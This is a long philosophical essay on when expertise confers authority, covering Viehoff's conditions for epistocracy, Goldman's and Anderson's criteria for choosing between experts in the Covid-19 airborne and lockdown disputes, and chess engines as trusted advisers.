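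In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) takes the case for epistocracy more seriously than his requirement might suggest. He starts from the fact that adults may overrule children when the gap in competence is large and the mistakes would be serious, and asks whether a large enough gap could also justify giving some adults more political power than others. He doesn't conclude that it could, but he thinks defenders of democracy need to answer the question. They can't just say that people have a right to make their own mistakes, because a voter's mistakes also affect everyone else.

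### Viehoff's two conditions

Viehoff tries to show that the wise lack authority, without himself deciding whose views are reasonable. He asks what people would gain by obeying them. Suppose a passenger on your flight has a heart attack, and a doctor on board can't carry out the resuscitation himself but can tell you what to do. You have a duty to help, and you will do it much better by following his orders than by guessing, so you ought to follow them. His authority compensates for your unreliability, so he would have no such authority if following him made you no more likely to do the right thing.

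So being an expert isn't enough. Having a doctor on board won't help you if you can't tell the doctor from a confident passenger. Viehoff's identifiability condition therefore requires people to be better at identifying the expert and what he directs than at judging the question themselves. They usually need to be quite a bit better, because experts make mistakes too.

Say a citizen has to choose between a true expert, who is right 90% of the time, and a false one, who is right 50% of the time. If she picks the true expert with probability q and does what he says, she will be right with probability

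0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q

If she would be right 60% of the time on her own, she should defer as long as q is above 0.25. Even choosing between them by coin toss would make her right 70% of the time. If she would be right 80% of the time on her own, she should defer only if q is above 0.75.

On these figures, the condition is weaker than Viehoff's wording suggests. The citizen who is right 60% of the time gains from deferring even if she finds the true expert only 30% of the time. But this is because the false expert is merely ignorant, so following him costs her little. In general, if she is right a fraction a of the time, the true expert e and the false expert w, she needs

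q > (a − w)/(e − w)

The condition gets stricter as the false expert gets worse:

| False expert's accuracy | q needed if she is right 60% of the time | q needed if she is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 30% | 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 63% | 88% |
| 0% | 67% | 89% |

If the true expert were always right and the false one always wrong, q would have to exceed a, which is how Viehoff states the condition. So the condition is easiest to meet when impostors guess and hardest when they are reliably wrong, as a demagogue or a cult leader may be.

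Political authority based on expertise would require broader knowledge. The doctor on the plane only needs to know how to save the passenger, not whether you ought to. A government claims to settle both how to do things and whether they ought to be done. For example, it tells parents to send their children to school, whatever the parents want for them. For expertise to give a ruler this authority, she would have to be better than her subjects at weighing everything that matters, including moral considerations.

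A government also claims authority over everyone in its territory. It settles who owns what, how the country defends itself and who looks after the poor, and it can't do any of this if each citizen obeys a different expert. Viehoff's convergence condition therefore requires most people to have reason to follow the same one. Identifiability doesn't guarantee this. Suppose there are ten candidates, one true expert who is right 90% of the time and nine others who are right half the time. Each citizen is right 60% of the time on her own and picks out the true expert 30% of the time. Deferring to the candidate she picks raises her accuracy to 62%, so every citizen has reason to defer. But only 30% of citizens follow the true expert, and if the rest split evenly, about 8% follow each of the other nine.

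### Looking for the wise, or for something else

Viehoff considers two ways a whole society might come to follow the same wise ruler. Under a transparent policy, people would know that the ruler's authority depends on her expertise and look for signs of it. Under an opaque policy, they would obey her for some other reason that happens to coincide with expertise, as small children obey their parents simply because they are their parents.

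A transparent policy works well for shoemakers. Most people can't make a shoe, but they can tell whether one fits, so they can agree on who makes good ones. Moral questions have no comparable test. The only way to check whether someone has judged well in the past is to judge the same cases yourself, so people with different considered views will disagree about which candidate has the better record. De George similarly argues that people looking for moral guidance choose guides who seem wise in the light of their own experience.

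People could instead judge candidates by how they think. Some good qualities are easy to recognise without making any moral judgement. For example, a person's colleagues may know that she is fair-minded about office budgets and football. But many people, including some of her would-be subjects, are just as fair-minded, so this quality won't single out one ruler. Sensitivity to what matters morally might single her out, but people have to use their own moral judgement to recognise it, so they disagree again. Viehoff concludes that people can't agree on any sign that would pick out a ruler.

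An opaque policy, one that works for reasons its followers don't understand, can avoid the disagreement over who is wise. In a hypothetical country, everyone obeys whoever comes top in a difficult examination in classical poetry because they think the gods favour poets. Citizens do benefit from obeying the winner, but only because the examination happens to attract thoughtful people with good political judgement.

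Viehoff doubts that such an arrangement would last. Rulers enjoy money and admiration, so ambitious people have a reason to acquire the feature that gets rulers obeyed, even if they lack the expertise. Rich families would hire poetry tutors. Citizens wouldn't change the examination when it stopped working, because they never knew what it was for. The rulers could change it but would have little reason to, and nobody supervises them as the state, to some extent, supervises parents. If the rulers were right 90% of the time for 20 years and 50% of the time for the next 60, always obeying them would mean being right 60% of the time overall, so someone who could have managed 60% on her own would have gained nothing.

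The argument against transparent policies is the stronger of the two. It assumes only that people who disagree about morality will also disagree about who the moral experts are, which seems very likely in a large, divided country. A monastery whose members share one outlook might well meet both conditions, and Viehoff accepts that his argument depends on facts about pluralistic societies. The argument against opaque policies needs more evidence than he gives. People who obey the best poet for religious reasons can still notice that they have run out of bread, and they may decide that the gods no longer want that poet to rule. This crude external test might remove the worst rulers even though nobody understands what made the earlier ones good. Viehoff considers a similar case, a democracy in which voters remove incompetent politicians. He doubts that this would keep rulers reliable enough,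 and he adds that if it did, the result would be a fairly harmless kind of epistocracy.

### Expert rule in technical fields

Epistocracy might work better if experts ruled only in fields where people can agree on who the experts are. In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Jeffrey proposes that specialist bodies make binding decisions in fields such as public health and climate science, without approval from elected officials. She argues that these fields have their own standards for judging expertise, and that the public generally trusts those standards. So citizens wouldn't have to work out who is wise about politics.

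Jeffrey's clearest example is disaster relief in the United States. As she describes it, the president appoints the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, and the agency's powers depend on the president or a state governor declaring an emergency. After Hurricane Katrina, critics blamed an inexperienced director and slow declarations. Jeffrey imagines merging FEMA with the National Weather Service, so that the agency would gain its powers automatically when forecasters found an emergency.

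This proposal avoids much of Viehoff's argument. He allows that a government's chief scientist may have authority over citizens if they have a democratically imposed duty to limit an infection and obeying her is the best way to do it. Like the doctor on the plane, she would be telling people how to do something they already have to do. Weather forecasters would be even easier to identify as experts because they have long public records.

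But officials can't decide whether to evacuate a city from a forecast alone. Suppose the forecasters put the chance of a flood at 10%. If an evacuation would cost $200 million and would prevent $1.5 billion of harm in a flood, it is worth ordering only when the chance is above 200/1,500, or about 13%. If officials put a higher value on the lives at risk and count the harm as $2.5 billion, the threshold falls to 8%, and they should order the evacuation. The forecasters can estimate the chance of a flood, but they have no special knowledge of what a life is worth in dollars, and the merged agency would have to use some figure for that.

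Jeffrey discusses a real case of this kind, the 2014 Ebola response in Liberia, which a government strategy team directed with a committee of technical experts. Some people rejected the team's measures and continued traditional healing and burial practices that endangered their communities. Researchers later called religious and cultural beliefs a major obstacle to the response. The team knew far better than most Liberians how the virus spread, but it was no better at judging how much a proper burial mattered. People could therefore accept everything it said about the virus and still reject its orders. Such refusals weaken Jeffrey's case in particular, because she defends expert rule mainly on the grounds that it works better.

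She proposes that specialist bodies issue directives with options, so that people with different values can comply in different ways. She compares this to a sleep researcher who lets her son choose between going to bed at ten and staying up later but napping after school. She acknowledges that this is harder to do in epidemics. An order to evacuate or pay a fine would place a heavy burden on a religious minority, some of whom couldn't afford the fine. A family that holds a funeral that could spread infection also puts its neighbours at risk. Somebody has to decide how much risk the neighbours should bear before anyone can list the acceptable options, and epidemiology can't settle that.

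Agreement on who the experts are may also be more fragile than Jeffrey suggests. Viehoff warns that determined campaigners can damage the public's ability to identify scientific experts, and he suggests that the political success of climate change denial may depend on this. Even people who agree that two rival scientists are both experts may still disagree about which one to follow.

A more promising arrangement would let elected officials set the threshold for an evacuation in advance and let forecasters decide when a storm has reached it. Jeffrey would count this as democracy, because the forecasters' power would come from the officials. It would still prevent a governor from delaying the evacuation during a flood.

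### What authority by office gains and gives up

Officeholders are much easier to identify than wise people. A citizen who can't tell which candidate is wiser can usually find out who won the election. If she has a duty to obey the winner because the country needs a common decision, she can fulfil it without being able to recognise wisdom.

Expertise can still help decide who gets the job, as it does when a town hires vehicle inspectors. Viehoff adds that people are better off under the more reliable candidate even if most of them can't tell which candidate that is. Only whoever makes the appointment has to be able to judge reliability.

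He doesn't think this gives experts a right to office. A great economist may deserve some recognition for her knowledge, but that could be a Nobel Prize rather than the finance ministry. Writing today's idea of expertise into a constitution may also be a mistake. A rule that only engineers can be president might suit a country building railways but later exclude the person it needs in an epidemic. Voters run less of this risk because they choose someone for only four years. If people accept an official's authority partly because they all had an equal say in choosing her, giving some of them extra votes might produce a better official but leave fewer people with a reason to obey her.

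When authority rests on office, people can obey it without believing it is right. A patient who defers to her doctor thinks he is probably right, but a citizen may obey a tax law she is certain is foolish, and parliament's vote for it gives her little reason to change her mind. If she judges tax policy correctly 80% of the time and parliament only 70%, she will sometimes have to follow a worse judgement than her own. In return, she gets a tax system that everyone else follows too. She can also keep arguing against the law while she pays, which would make little sense if she paid because she thought parliament knew better.

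People also need to agree on how to fill an office. If the losing side in an election refuses to accept the result, the two sides fight for control like the sailors on Plato's ship. But counting votes is arithmetic, and officials can recount them while observers from both parties watch.

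## The Covid-19 disputes: choosing between rival experts

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, no decisive test could settle which experts were right. Governments, hospitals and schools had to protect people from a new virus while highly credentialed experts gave them conflicting advice, first about how the virus spread and later about how hard to try to stop it.

### Droplets or air

In February 2020 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), told a press conference that the virus was airborne. According to Al Jazeera's *Two years of COVID*, he took this back a few minutes later, after the director of the WHO's emergencies programme spoke to him quietly. On 28 March the organisation tweeted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". It said the virus spread mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which were too heavy to hang in the air.

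The difference mattered because people can largely avoid falling droplets by keeping their distance and washing their hands. If the virus also spreads through aerosols, tiny particles that drift on air currents, someone across the room can infect them, so they also need fresh air and better masks.

Scientists who study aerosols had been worried since early February. They say they warned the WHO at the start of the pandemic but got no acknowledgement for three months, according to a summary by CIDRAP, an American infectious disease centre. In July 239 scientists backed an open letter asking the WHO to recognise airborne spread. On 9 July the WHO published a scientific brief that still stressed droplets and close contact, but accepted for the first time that aerosols might play a part, according to the timeline *Changing views of how COVID spreads*. The WHO did not use the word "airborne" on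 its website until 23 December 2021, according to Nature's *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (2022).

A layperson could have checked some of this in March 2020. In still air, a small water droplet of diameter d falls at a steady speed of roughly

v = ρgd²/18μ

where ρ is the density of water, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the viscosity of air. Falling 1.5 metres, about the height of a person's mouth, therefore takes much longer for small droplets:

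| Diameter (thousandths of a millimetre) | Time to fall 1.5 metres |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 33 minutes |

The WHO was right that large droplets soon reach the floor, but people also breathe out small ones that can cross a room before landing. Anyone with a physics textbook could have worked this out, but they couldn't have learned from it whether the small droplets carried enough live virus to make anyone ill.

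Better evidence came in May, when American health officials reported that 53 of the 61 people at a choir practice in Washington State had caught the virus or probably had. Droplets that travel only a metre or so can't easily explain that many infections in one evening. But the singers had sat close together and shared snacks, so someone who believed droplets spread the virus could still explain the outbreak.

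It was also unclear which profession was the expert on how Covid-19 spreads. Aerosol physicists knew how particles of different sizes move through a room, while infection-control doctors knew how diseases had spread through hospital wards and how much virus it usually takes to infect someone. The question required both kinds of knowledge, and members of each group were close to laypeople in the other's field. A citizen who wanted to defer to the experts would have struggled to decide which group to follow.

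### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Long before the pandemic, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) how a novice who knows too little to judge experts' claims directly can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five things the novice can look at: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and what people who assess experts think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

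Goldman accepts that novices can seldom judge the arguments, since most of the premises are what he calls esoteric, meaning only experts can tell whether they are true. But novices can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers everything the other says, and the other never answers back, that is some sign that the first knows more.

This test helped the aerosol scientists a little in the airborne dispute. They had an answer to the claim that droplets are too heavy to float, whereas the WHO had only put the word "FACT" in front of its view. But most people saw only tweets and headlines, which don't show who answered whom. The test can also favour the wrong side. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show that a speaker is a practised debater, and a crank who has spent years on one theory will usually have a reply ready.

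Counting experts seems easier, but Goldman shows that their number means little unless they are at least partly independent. Suppose that experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. A novice who learns this should multiply her odds on H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

where X and Y stand for each expert's believing H. If X gets yes-or-no questions right 80% of the time, the first bracket is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If Y is equally good and fully independent, the second bracket is also 4, so the odds rise sixteenfold. But if Y believes whatever X believes, the second bracket is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing, even though Y is right exactly as often as X. The same holds if Y copies X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to do so when X is right. A guru with a thousand such followers still counts once.

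In March 2020 a novice could have found health agencies in many countries giving much the same advice as the WHO. If the agencies had taken it from the WHO, their agreement provided little more evidence than a single opinion. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman replied that this is a bad default because people in one field commonly learn from the same third person. Doctors who trained on the same textbooks are an example.

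The open letter's 239 supporters were nearly half of the relevant experts if there were 500 of them, but less than half a per cent if there were 50,000, and a list of signatures doesn't include the people who refused to sign. Some of the 239 had probably studied the evidence for themselves, while others may have trusted the organisers. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about independence isn't true in general and that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. He has a point, since a scientist who can't check a claim may still be good at choosing which colleague to believe. But a novice would need to know that the signatories were good at this, and she can't learn that from a list of names.

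Both sides included distinguished researchers, so credentials didn't distinguish them. The WHO also had authority from its official role, which was easy to mistake for a credential. That role was a good reason to look to the WHO for a common policy, but a much weaker reason to believe its claims about physics.

Evidence about experts' interests can be powerful. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Nobody in the airborne dispute had such an obvious motive. As IFLScience points out, airborne spread made expensive precautions such as isolation wards and high-grade N95 masks more important, so health services short of money and masks had some reason to prefer the droplet explanation. The WHO had a public statement to defend. Aerosol scientists could expect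 more attention and funding if aerosols mattered. A novice who looked for motives would have found them on both sides and had no good way to compare them.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for choosing between rival experts. His example is an astronomer who predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Today only an expert can tell whether she is right, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the eclipse happens.

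The public could never directly observe that Covid-19 was airborne, but it eventually saw the WHO move towards its critics' position. That was good evidence against the WHO's earlier position, because organisations rarely like conceding that their opponents had a point. But the shift came almost 21 months after the tweet, and people who relied on it were still taking the WHO's word. The shift should count in the aerosol scientists' favour the next time they disagree with infection-control doctors about ventilation, but it is only one case and gives little evidence of who would be right about vaccines.

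A careful layperson in July 2020 had good reason to think the WHO had been too certain, but not enough to be sure it was wrong. Many decisions didn't require more certainty than that. Opening a classroom window lets out a little heat, so it was worth doing even if the chance that aerosols mattered was only 20%. Replacing the ventilation in every school was a much harder choice, and it depended heavily on whether the chance was 20% or 90%.

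### How much can a layperson judge?

Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, is more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge which scientists to trust. She gives them a ranking of expertise, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to active researchers and the leaders of the field. She also lists signs of dishonesty, such as quoting opponents out of context, and of irresponsibility, such as refusing to share data.

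One of her signs, repeating a claim without answering the evidence against it, is particularly easy to spot. Suppose someone who rejects evolution claims that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists half a dozen that link a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and he just repeats the claim. You can see that he hasn't answered without knowing anything about whales. If he had replied that two of the fossils were reptiles, you would need an expert to tell you whether he was right.

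Anderson tests her criteria on climate change. A web search for "global warming" returned Wikipedia's article first, and the pages it linked to described a survey of the scientific literature. About 75% of the papers accepted that people were warming the planet, 25% took no position and none rejected it. The information was easy to find, yet many Americans still doubted the science. Anderson blames the news media, social circles divided by party, and a habit of distrusting experts whose findings clash with one's values. She thinks people can judge experts well but are often not inclined to.

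Climate change is a favourable case for Anderson's method, since researchers had been converging on an answer for decades. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts reach a consensus and then to accept it. In March 2020, someone following this advice would probably have searched the web, found that the WHO and several national agencies agreed, and concluded that there was already a consensus. Her ranking of experts wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because it places researchers in the field above scientists outside it. An aerosol physicist therefore ranks near the top if the field is the physics of the air, but near the middle if it is infectious disease.

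Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*), argues that this sort of problem is general. He agrees that Goldman's criteria pick out good experts, but objects that applying them well takes expertise, at least in the disputes where people most want help.

Independence is his best example. Critics of climate science don't usually deny that most climate scientists agree, but they attribute the agreement to groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know how much the scientists rely on each other and whether that is too much. Some reliance is healthy, because nobody can repeat every experiment. A biologist, for example, is right to reject ideas that conflict with evolution even if she has never studied the evidence for it herself. The healthy amount varies by field, and mostly only insiders know what it is. Novices would have similar trouble with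 the other criteria. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of those casting doubt on climate science, so checking credentials wouldn't have exposed them.

Levy compares the novice's position to epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field judges a question in another. Philosophers generally regard such judgements as unreliable. Levy argues that if a virologist shouldn't trust her own judgement on the economics of lockdowns, a novice has even less reason to trust his own about which economist is right. In practice, people use the criteria to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts the big universities will trust a professor from one of them, while someone who trusts other institutions will trust the people they recommend. Both have checked credentials, and the one with unreliable sources won't choose experts any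 better by checking more carefully.

Levy adds that if a criterion easily settled a dispute, people would have used it and the dispute would be over. This explains why the criteria look weak in the famous cases. It also means that they have settled many other disputes, so the famous cases alone are not a fair test of them.

His conclusion is still too strong. A criterion can be worth using even if a novice applies it less well than an expert would. If looking at who answers whose arguments raises her chance of choosing the right expert from 50% to 60%, she is better off, provided that nobody has rigged the debate to fool her. Levy would reply that somebody usually has rigged it in disputes like the one over climate change. But there is little sign of rigging in the airborne dispute, and his advice to "trust well" gives no guidance there. The WHO and the signatories' universities were all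 mainstream institutions, so someone who trusted well could have trusted either side.

### The Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum

The airborne dispute was about a fact, but in October 2020 experts disagreed over a policy. Three professors, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, published the Great Barrington Declaration. They argued that lockdowns were doing great harm, and that people at low risk should go back to normal life and build up immunity by catching the virus while society protected the old and the ill. Later that month other researchers replied in the medical journal The Lancet with the John Snow Memorandum. They said that nobody could shield the vulnerable while the virus spread freely among everyone else, and that governments should keep infections low until vaccines and treatments arrived.

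A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows where the factual disagreement lay. A country has 10 million vulnerable people, whose risk of dying if they catch the virus is 5%, and 50 million others, whose risk is 0.05%. If 60% of the others catch it, 15,000 of them die. The number of deaths among the vulnerable depends on how well the shielding works:

| Share of vulnerable people infected | Deaths among them | Total deaths |
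|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 65,000 |
| 40% | 200,000 | 215,000 |

Both sides knew that the risk rose steeply with age, and a layperson could confirm it from published death figures. But the policy's success depended on the left-hand column, and no country had tried shielding on that scale. A layperson could see that this evidence was missing but could not supply it. She might also have noted that many old people live with their families or depend on carers who go home at night, which suggests that 2% was optimistic.

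Even knowing everything in the table for certain wouldn't have settled the policy. Two people could agree that shielding would lead to 65,000 deaths, and that restrictions would prevent most of them but deprive millions of children of half a year's schooling, and still disagree about which was worse. Asking which group were the better scientists therefore addressed only part of the dispute. The signatories on both sides made the rest easy to overlook by presenting their policies as what the science supported.

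Goldman's criteria worked poorly here. Both sides had eminent professors. Counting signatures was useless because anyone could sign the Declaration online, and journalists soon found invented doctors on the list. The Declaration loses credibility under Anderson's criteria because it appealed to the public before it had persuaded other experts. The Memorandum did appear in a leading journal, but it too was a statement of position rather than a report of an experiment.

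Within weeks, on 9 November, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine had worked well in a large trial. Until then, nobody could say how long people following the Memorandum would have to wait. Now the wait had a likely end, which made letting people catch the virus in the meantime look much worse. A layperson who was undecided in October could reasonably have made up her mind in November without learning anything new about epidemiology.

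No later event tested the policies against each other, and the harms of lockdown are hard to measure even in hindsight. Levy points out that experts still disagree about how many people the 2008 recession killed. One estimate is at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another is more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but there is also evidence that total deaths tend to fall during recessions. If researchers can't agree on that, a citizen can hardly use the effects of lockdown to judge which experts were right in 2020.

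### Does an expert need the public's trust?

The philosophers Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik drew a more radical lesson from another such dispute. In September 2021 the British government's vaccine advisory committee declined to recommend Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15. It judged the medical benefit too small, given uncertainty about a rare inflammation of the heart. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was recommending the vaccines for the same age group. A few days later the British government decided to offer them anyway, partly to keep children in school.

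Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023) argue in *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy* that being right is neither necessary nor sufficient for expert authority. Experts are often wrong or uncertain, especially about a new virus, and people still call them experts. The public can't identify experts by checking who is right, because people who could do that wouldn't need experts. Giubilini and colleagues conclude that, in matters that affect the public, part of what makes someone an expert is that the public trusts her as one. Experts should earn this trust by being open about their doubts, their disagreements and the value judgements behind their advice.

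In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) replied in the same journal issue that authority doesn't depend on the audience. A witness with a better view of an accident than another is the better authority on what happened, whether or not anyone believes her. Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth, was right even though nobody believed her. Watson also asks how many people would have to trust someone to make her an expert, and what happens if large groups trust both creationists and biologists. If public trust makes someone an expert, a good expert who loses that trust no longer has any claim to it, so it is hard to see what the public has done wrong.

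He adds a case in which public pressure led to a worse decision. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, an old North Sea oil installation. Environmental groups objected, and the company cut it up on land instead. A later analysis, which all parties accepted, found that sinking it would have been better for the environment.

Much of this dispute disappears once we separate whether people defer to experts from whether they have good reason to. Giubilini and his colleagues define expert authority as the extent to which people trust experts to give reliable information, so an expert needs an audience to have it. Watson is asking whom people ought to believe, and he is clearly right about that, since a vaccine's popularity doesn't make it safer. But a health agency that deserves trust and doesn't get it will fail to protect people, so it also matters whether people trust experts.

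There is still disagreement about whether openness helps. Watson thinks that even if the CDC had been humble, honest and transparent and the British committee the opposite, the public would have had no better reason to believe one over the other and should have suspended judgement. That seems hasty, because a body that admits its mistakes is more likely to correct them, so its openness is at least weak evidence that it is right. His other point is stronger. People who see more of how experts work may trust them less simply because they don't understand what they are seeing. When somebody leaked the emails of British climate scientists in 2009, for example, many readers took ordinary scientific shop talk for fraud.

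Hiding disagreement has its own dangers. Giubilini and colleagues describe a dengue vaccine that some countries introduced between 2015 and 2017, although at least one group of experts had warned of the risks. The harm they predicted occurred, and trust in all vaccines fell sharply in the affected communities. If officials had said at the start that some experts were worried, fewer people might have accepted the vaccine, but those who did would have had less reason to feel deceived.

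The British and American experts may also have hardly disagreed about the science. *Expertise, Values, Scientific Advice* (2025) argues that the main problem was an unclear standard for vaccinating children, because nobody had settled which benefits should count, and for whom. If so, working out which committee had the better scientists would not have helped a parent choose between them.

### Losing trust or moving it

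Surveys show that Americans' confidence in scientists fell during the pandemic. Giubilini and colleagues report that it stayed at about 40% for three decades and then dropped below 30%. These figures appear to count only people with a great deal of confidence. In the Pew Research Center's surveys, which also count people with a fair amount, the share was 86% in January 2019, 87% in April 2020, 73% in October 2023 and 76% in October 2024. So most Americans still had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists after the worst of the disputes.

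Nearly all of the fall was among Republicans. Between April 2020 and October 2024, Pew's figure for them dropped from 85% to 66%, while the figure for Democrats slipped from 91% to 88%. The split is older than the pandemic. Watson, citing the sociologist Gil Eyal, says that in the early 1970s conservatives were more likely than liberals or moderates to have a great deal of confidence in science, and that by 2010 they were the least likely. The decline was steepest among conservatives with degrees, so ignorance of science does not explain it well.

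These figures don't show that the experts' disagreements caused the fall. Republicans and Democrats could both see that the WHO had changed its position, but only one group lost much confidence. Lockdowns, mask rules and the politicians who defended them are at least as likely to have caused it. Watson mentions a British finding that fits this explanation. People who read about a genetically modified food made fairly reasonable estimates of its safety, but their confidence fell sharply if they also heard that the government was satisfied with it.

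Experiments can isolate the effect of disagreement better than surveys, because researchers decide what each participant reads. A 2020 review of such experiments by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that the effect depends on the kind of uncertainty. Telling people about error margins and probabilities generally did no harm and sometimes increased their trust, whereas showing them scientists in conflict tended to reduce it. This complicates the advice to be open about everything, because a range of estimates and a quarrel between professors may reflect the same state of knowledge. News reports can also make experts look more divided than they are. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, note that the media sometimes blur the line between experts and non-experts, or include people with a stake in the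 outcome.

Confidence in an expert body can also fall either because people switch to other experts or because they stop trusting experts altogether. Suppose 100 people trust the national health agency. A year later, 70 still do, 20 have switched to a dissenting professor and 10 trust no expert. A survey about the agency will show a drop of 30 points, though only 10 people have given up on experts. The other 20 may defer to the professor as completely as they did to the agency. Giubilini and colleagues cite the view that this is what usually happens, with trust moving from some experts to others rather than falling overall.

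The result is much the same for the agency, because 30 people no longer follow its advice. This makes it harder to meet Viehoff's convergence condition, that most people have reason to follow the same expert. The 10 who have given up on experts might come back if they saw the agency's predictions come true. But the other 20 already have an expert who can explain those predictions away. The agency would have to persuade them that he is the worse guide, which would be difficult because they would probably ask him about that too.

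Behaviour is no easier to interpret than survey answers. By early 2023, only about 10% of parents in the United States and Canada had vaccinated their children under five against Covid-19, although most experts presumably thought the vaccine was beneficial. Some parents who hadn't may have stopped believing doctors, and some may have been following the experts who had doubts. Others may have trusted their doctor and noticed that he didn't seem very worried about Covid-19 in toddlers.

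## Chess engines and machine-checked proofs: testing the source and testing the answer

Nobody could rerun the autumn of 2020 under the other policy to see which epidemiologists were right. Chess players can find out who is better by playing, and anyone who knows the rules can see who won. Such outside tests do not always weaken expert authority. Chess engines, the programs that evaluate positions and choose moves, now have more authority than any human player. Tournament officials search grandmasters for hidden phones because an engine's advice on a few moves could decide a game. A cheat who plays those moves without knowing the reasons for them defers to the engine almost completely.

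### From Deep Blue to engines that play better alone

IBM's computer Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov resigned the second game of the rematch, and his helpers told him the next day that he could probably have forced a draw. He seems to have assumed that the computer had calculated a win when it hadn't. Six games were too few to show which was the better player, and IBM never gave him a third match.

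Kasparov then tried playing with computers instead of against them. In 1998 he and Veselin Topalov each used an engine during a match in León, Spain, and drew 3–3. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0. The engines caught both players' oversights, which took away much of Kasparov's advantage.

In 2005 an online chess tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Hydra, a chess supercomputer playing without human help, did not reach the final. Kasparov thought the amateurs won because they were good at directing their engines, for instance by choosing which positions to examine more deeply.

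Engines soon needed less help. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, 4–2. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, played four games against the engine Stockfish. He had help from an older engine in some games and an extra pawn in the others, and he drew two and lost two. Four games are weak evidence, and his engine was much weaker than Stockfish, but in 1997 few people would have expected such a strong player to need this help.

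A simple model with made-up numbers shows how the same human partner can go from helping an engine to harming it. In a game of 40 moves, the partner catches half of the engine's serious errors. He also overrules one in a hundred of its good moves, and a tenth of his replacements are serious errors.

| Engine's serious errors | Errors per game, engine alone | Errors per game, with partner |
|---|---|---|
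| 1 move in 50 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 1 move in 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The partner plays as well in the second row as in the first, but he has fewer errors to catch and as many chances to spoil a good move. The model also overstates how many errors he would catch, since a very strong engine's errors are harder to spot.

Ratings show how large the gap has become. Chess uses the Elo system, in which a player rated D points above an opponent should score, on average,

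1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. The best engines are at about 3600 on their own lists. If the two scales matched, an engine would score about 98% against Carlsen at his peak. They don't quite match, because engines earn their ratings against other engines, but no grandmaster seriously claims that he could win such a match.

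People are most likely to still improve on an engine's play in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move and the rules allow engines. A good player may gain a little by choosing which lines the engine searches for longer. But top correspondence players draw the great majority of their games, so it is now hard to tell from results whether a skilled player does better than someone who copies the engine's moves. In faster games, where a person has only minutes to second-guess the engine, there is little reason to think that human input helps.

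### A test the engine keeps passing

The checking claim predicts that people will second-guess an expert they can test, but a test gives them a reason to do so only if the expert sometimes fails it. Chess players tested engines thousands of times and the engines won, so the tests gave players no reason to overrule them.

The test also measures the engine's results, not its individual moves. A club player who sees an engine offer a knight for no visible gain can't tell whether the sacrifice works. She could ask a grandmaster, but he is less likely to be right than the engine. She can see that the engine beats the best human players, so she has excellent reason to trust a move she can't judge herself. Like a weather forecaster's published score, the engine's record is a test of the source, and it leaves her dependent on the engine for every new position.

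Grandmasters, on the other hand, lost authority as the checking claim predicts. In 1985 an amateur reading a grandmaster's notes on a game mostly had to take his word that a move was brilliant. Now she can check the notes with an engine on her phone. People who barely know the rules watch a live engine evaluation and call the world champion's move a blunder, and they are usually right, but only because they are deferring to the engine.

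Disputes over who the expert is cause little trouble in chess. If two engines recommend different moves, their owners can play out the position a few hundred times from each side. Players also agree on what counts as winning, unlike citizens looking for a wise ruler.

Chess players still depart from engine advice, often with good reason. An engine rates a move by what happens if the player goes on playing as well as an engine. Suppose its first choice wins if the player then finds five difficult moves in a row, and loses if she misses any of them. If she has an 85% chance of finding each one, she will find all five only 0.85⁵, or 44%, of the time. Her expected score is 0.44, so she would do better to take a safe draw, worth 0.5. She can choose the draw and still agree with the engine that the other move wins with perfect play.

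Grandmasters also avoid the opening moves an engine rates highest when they expect their opponent to have memorised the replies. And engines occasionally rate one side as clearly ahead in blocked positions where a person can see that neither side can make progress. These exceptions are narrow, and a player who often thinks she has found one is probably wrong.

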